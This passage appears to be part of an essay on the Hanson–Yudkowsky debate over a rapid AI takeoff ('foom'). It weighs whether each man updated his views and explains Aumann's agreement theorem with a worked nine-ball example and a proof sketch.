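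One reading of the record is that both men hardened in their views. Collier calls the beliefs behind Yudkowsky's old posts "fixed, resilient, with the strength of diamond", a joke about the tiny diamond-strong machines in his takeover stories. The best evidence is that Yudkowsky changed a premise but kept his conclusion. In 2006 he assumed that programmers would design an AI's mind in detail, and argued that its values would change unpredictably as it improved itself. In 2025 he and Soares argued that an AI will have alien values because developers grow its mind by training and cannot design it. Collier points out that training on human writing could equally be a reason to expect more human-like values.

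Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a related complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have an interest in the answer because they run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They wrote that AI safety has no standard argument or central text to respond to, and took Yudkowsky as its central figure. The charge of unfalsifiability in their title is too strong if it covers his whole career, because in 2008 he listed outcomes that would count against him. It is a stronger criticism of how he has since treated the outcome that came closest to happening.

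Hanson has a similar habit of discounting new systems. He treated AlphaGo Zero as one more tool, the models of 2022 as weak evidence because powerful AI was still a long way off, and ChatGPT as "especially unlike" the systems people feared. Each reply was reasonable when he made it, but taken together they mean that few AI systems could change his mind before one had begun to outgrow its rivals. Because he believes powerful AI is far away, he can also discount whatever current systems do and keep his view of foom.

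On the other reading, both men changed their minds on important points. Yudkowsky admitted that his long scepticism about neural networks was a mistake, as Collier acknowledges. He gave up the assumption that a very fast rise needs self-improvement, and in 2013 he gave more weight to the possibility of a takeoff among many AIs. He also abandoned the plan that his institute had existed to carry out. Hanson accepted that architecture matters more than he had thought, and described a route to foom through size alone that he had ignored in his modules argument.

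The second reading is right about both men's reasons and about Yudkowsky's advice, while the first is right about the conclusions they care about most. A person can reasonably keep a conclusion after one argument for it fails, but only if a new argument is strong enough to support the old confidence. Neither man has shown that his new argument is strong enough by restating his probability after the change.

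### The agreement theorem

If both men were perfectly rational, their disagreement should not have lasted. Yudkowsky raised this point in 2011, citing a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Suppose two people have the same prior, so that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Each then learns something different and draws the correct conclusions from it. If their new probabilities for some event are *common knowledge*, meaning that each knows both figures, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end, then the two probabilities must be equal.

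This can happen even if the two never discuss their evidence, as in the following example. A machine draws one of nine balls, numbered 1 to 9, each equally likely. Ann and Bob each estimate the chance that it is ball 3 or ball 4. Ann learns which of the groups 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 contains the ball, and Bob learns which of 1–4, 5–8 and 9 contains it. Each knows what the other's groups are. The ball is number 1.

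1. Ann knows that the ball is 1, 2 or 3, so she says 1/3.
2. Bob knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and Ann's answer rules out none of these. He says 1/2.
3. Ann can now tell that the ball is no higher than 4, because otherwise Bob would have said 0. If her group had been 4–6, she would know that it was ball 4 and say 1. She says 1/3 again.
4. Bob therefore rules out ball 4 and changes his answer to 1/3.

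Bob adopts Ann's figure and Ann keeps hers, so the theorem does not require people to settle on a figure halfway between their own. Ann's refusal to change her figure gives Bob evidence.

For the general proof, let M be the smallest set of possibilities that is common knowledge between them (balls 1, 2 and 3 at the end of the example). Ann's information divides M into parts. If it is common knowledge that her probability is p, it must be p in every part, so the average over M is p. The same reasoning about Bob's probability, q, shows that this average is also q, so p = q.

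Hanson and Yudkowsky don't meet the theorem's conditions. It applies to two probabilities for the same event, and they have not always meant the same event by "foom". Hanson usually meant a takeover within weeks or months, while Yudkowsky allowed two years. Their probabilities also weren't common knowledge, since Hanson had to estimate Yudkowsky's.

Hanson and Yudkowsky may not share a prior either. Before seeing any evidence, one person might think it quite likely that intelligence has a simple general core, and another might think it very unlikely. The theorem does not determine which of them should give way. Neither man claims to reason perfectly. During the 2008 exchange, they had already discussed how disagreements arise, in posts such as Yudkowsky's "The Mechanics of Disagreement".

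These failures explain how the dispute could last, but they do not fully justify it. An intelligent and well-informed opponent's opinion is still some evidence, and each man needs a reason to think the other is the one making the mistake. The example also depends on Ann and Bob continuing to answer each other. In June 2022 Hanson wrote in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* that he had read only a small fraction of the newer work on AI risk. He added that others in the discussion seemed not to have engaged with him for years, and asked readers to show him what he was missing.
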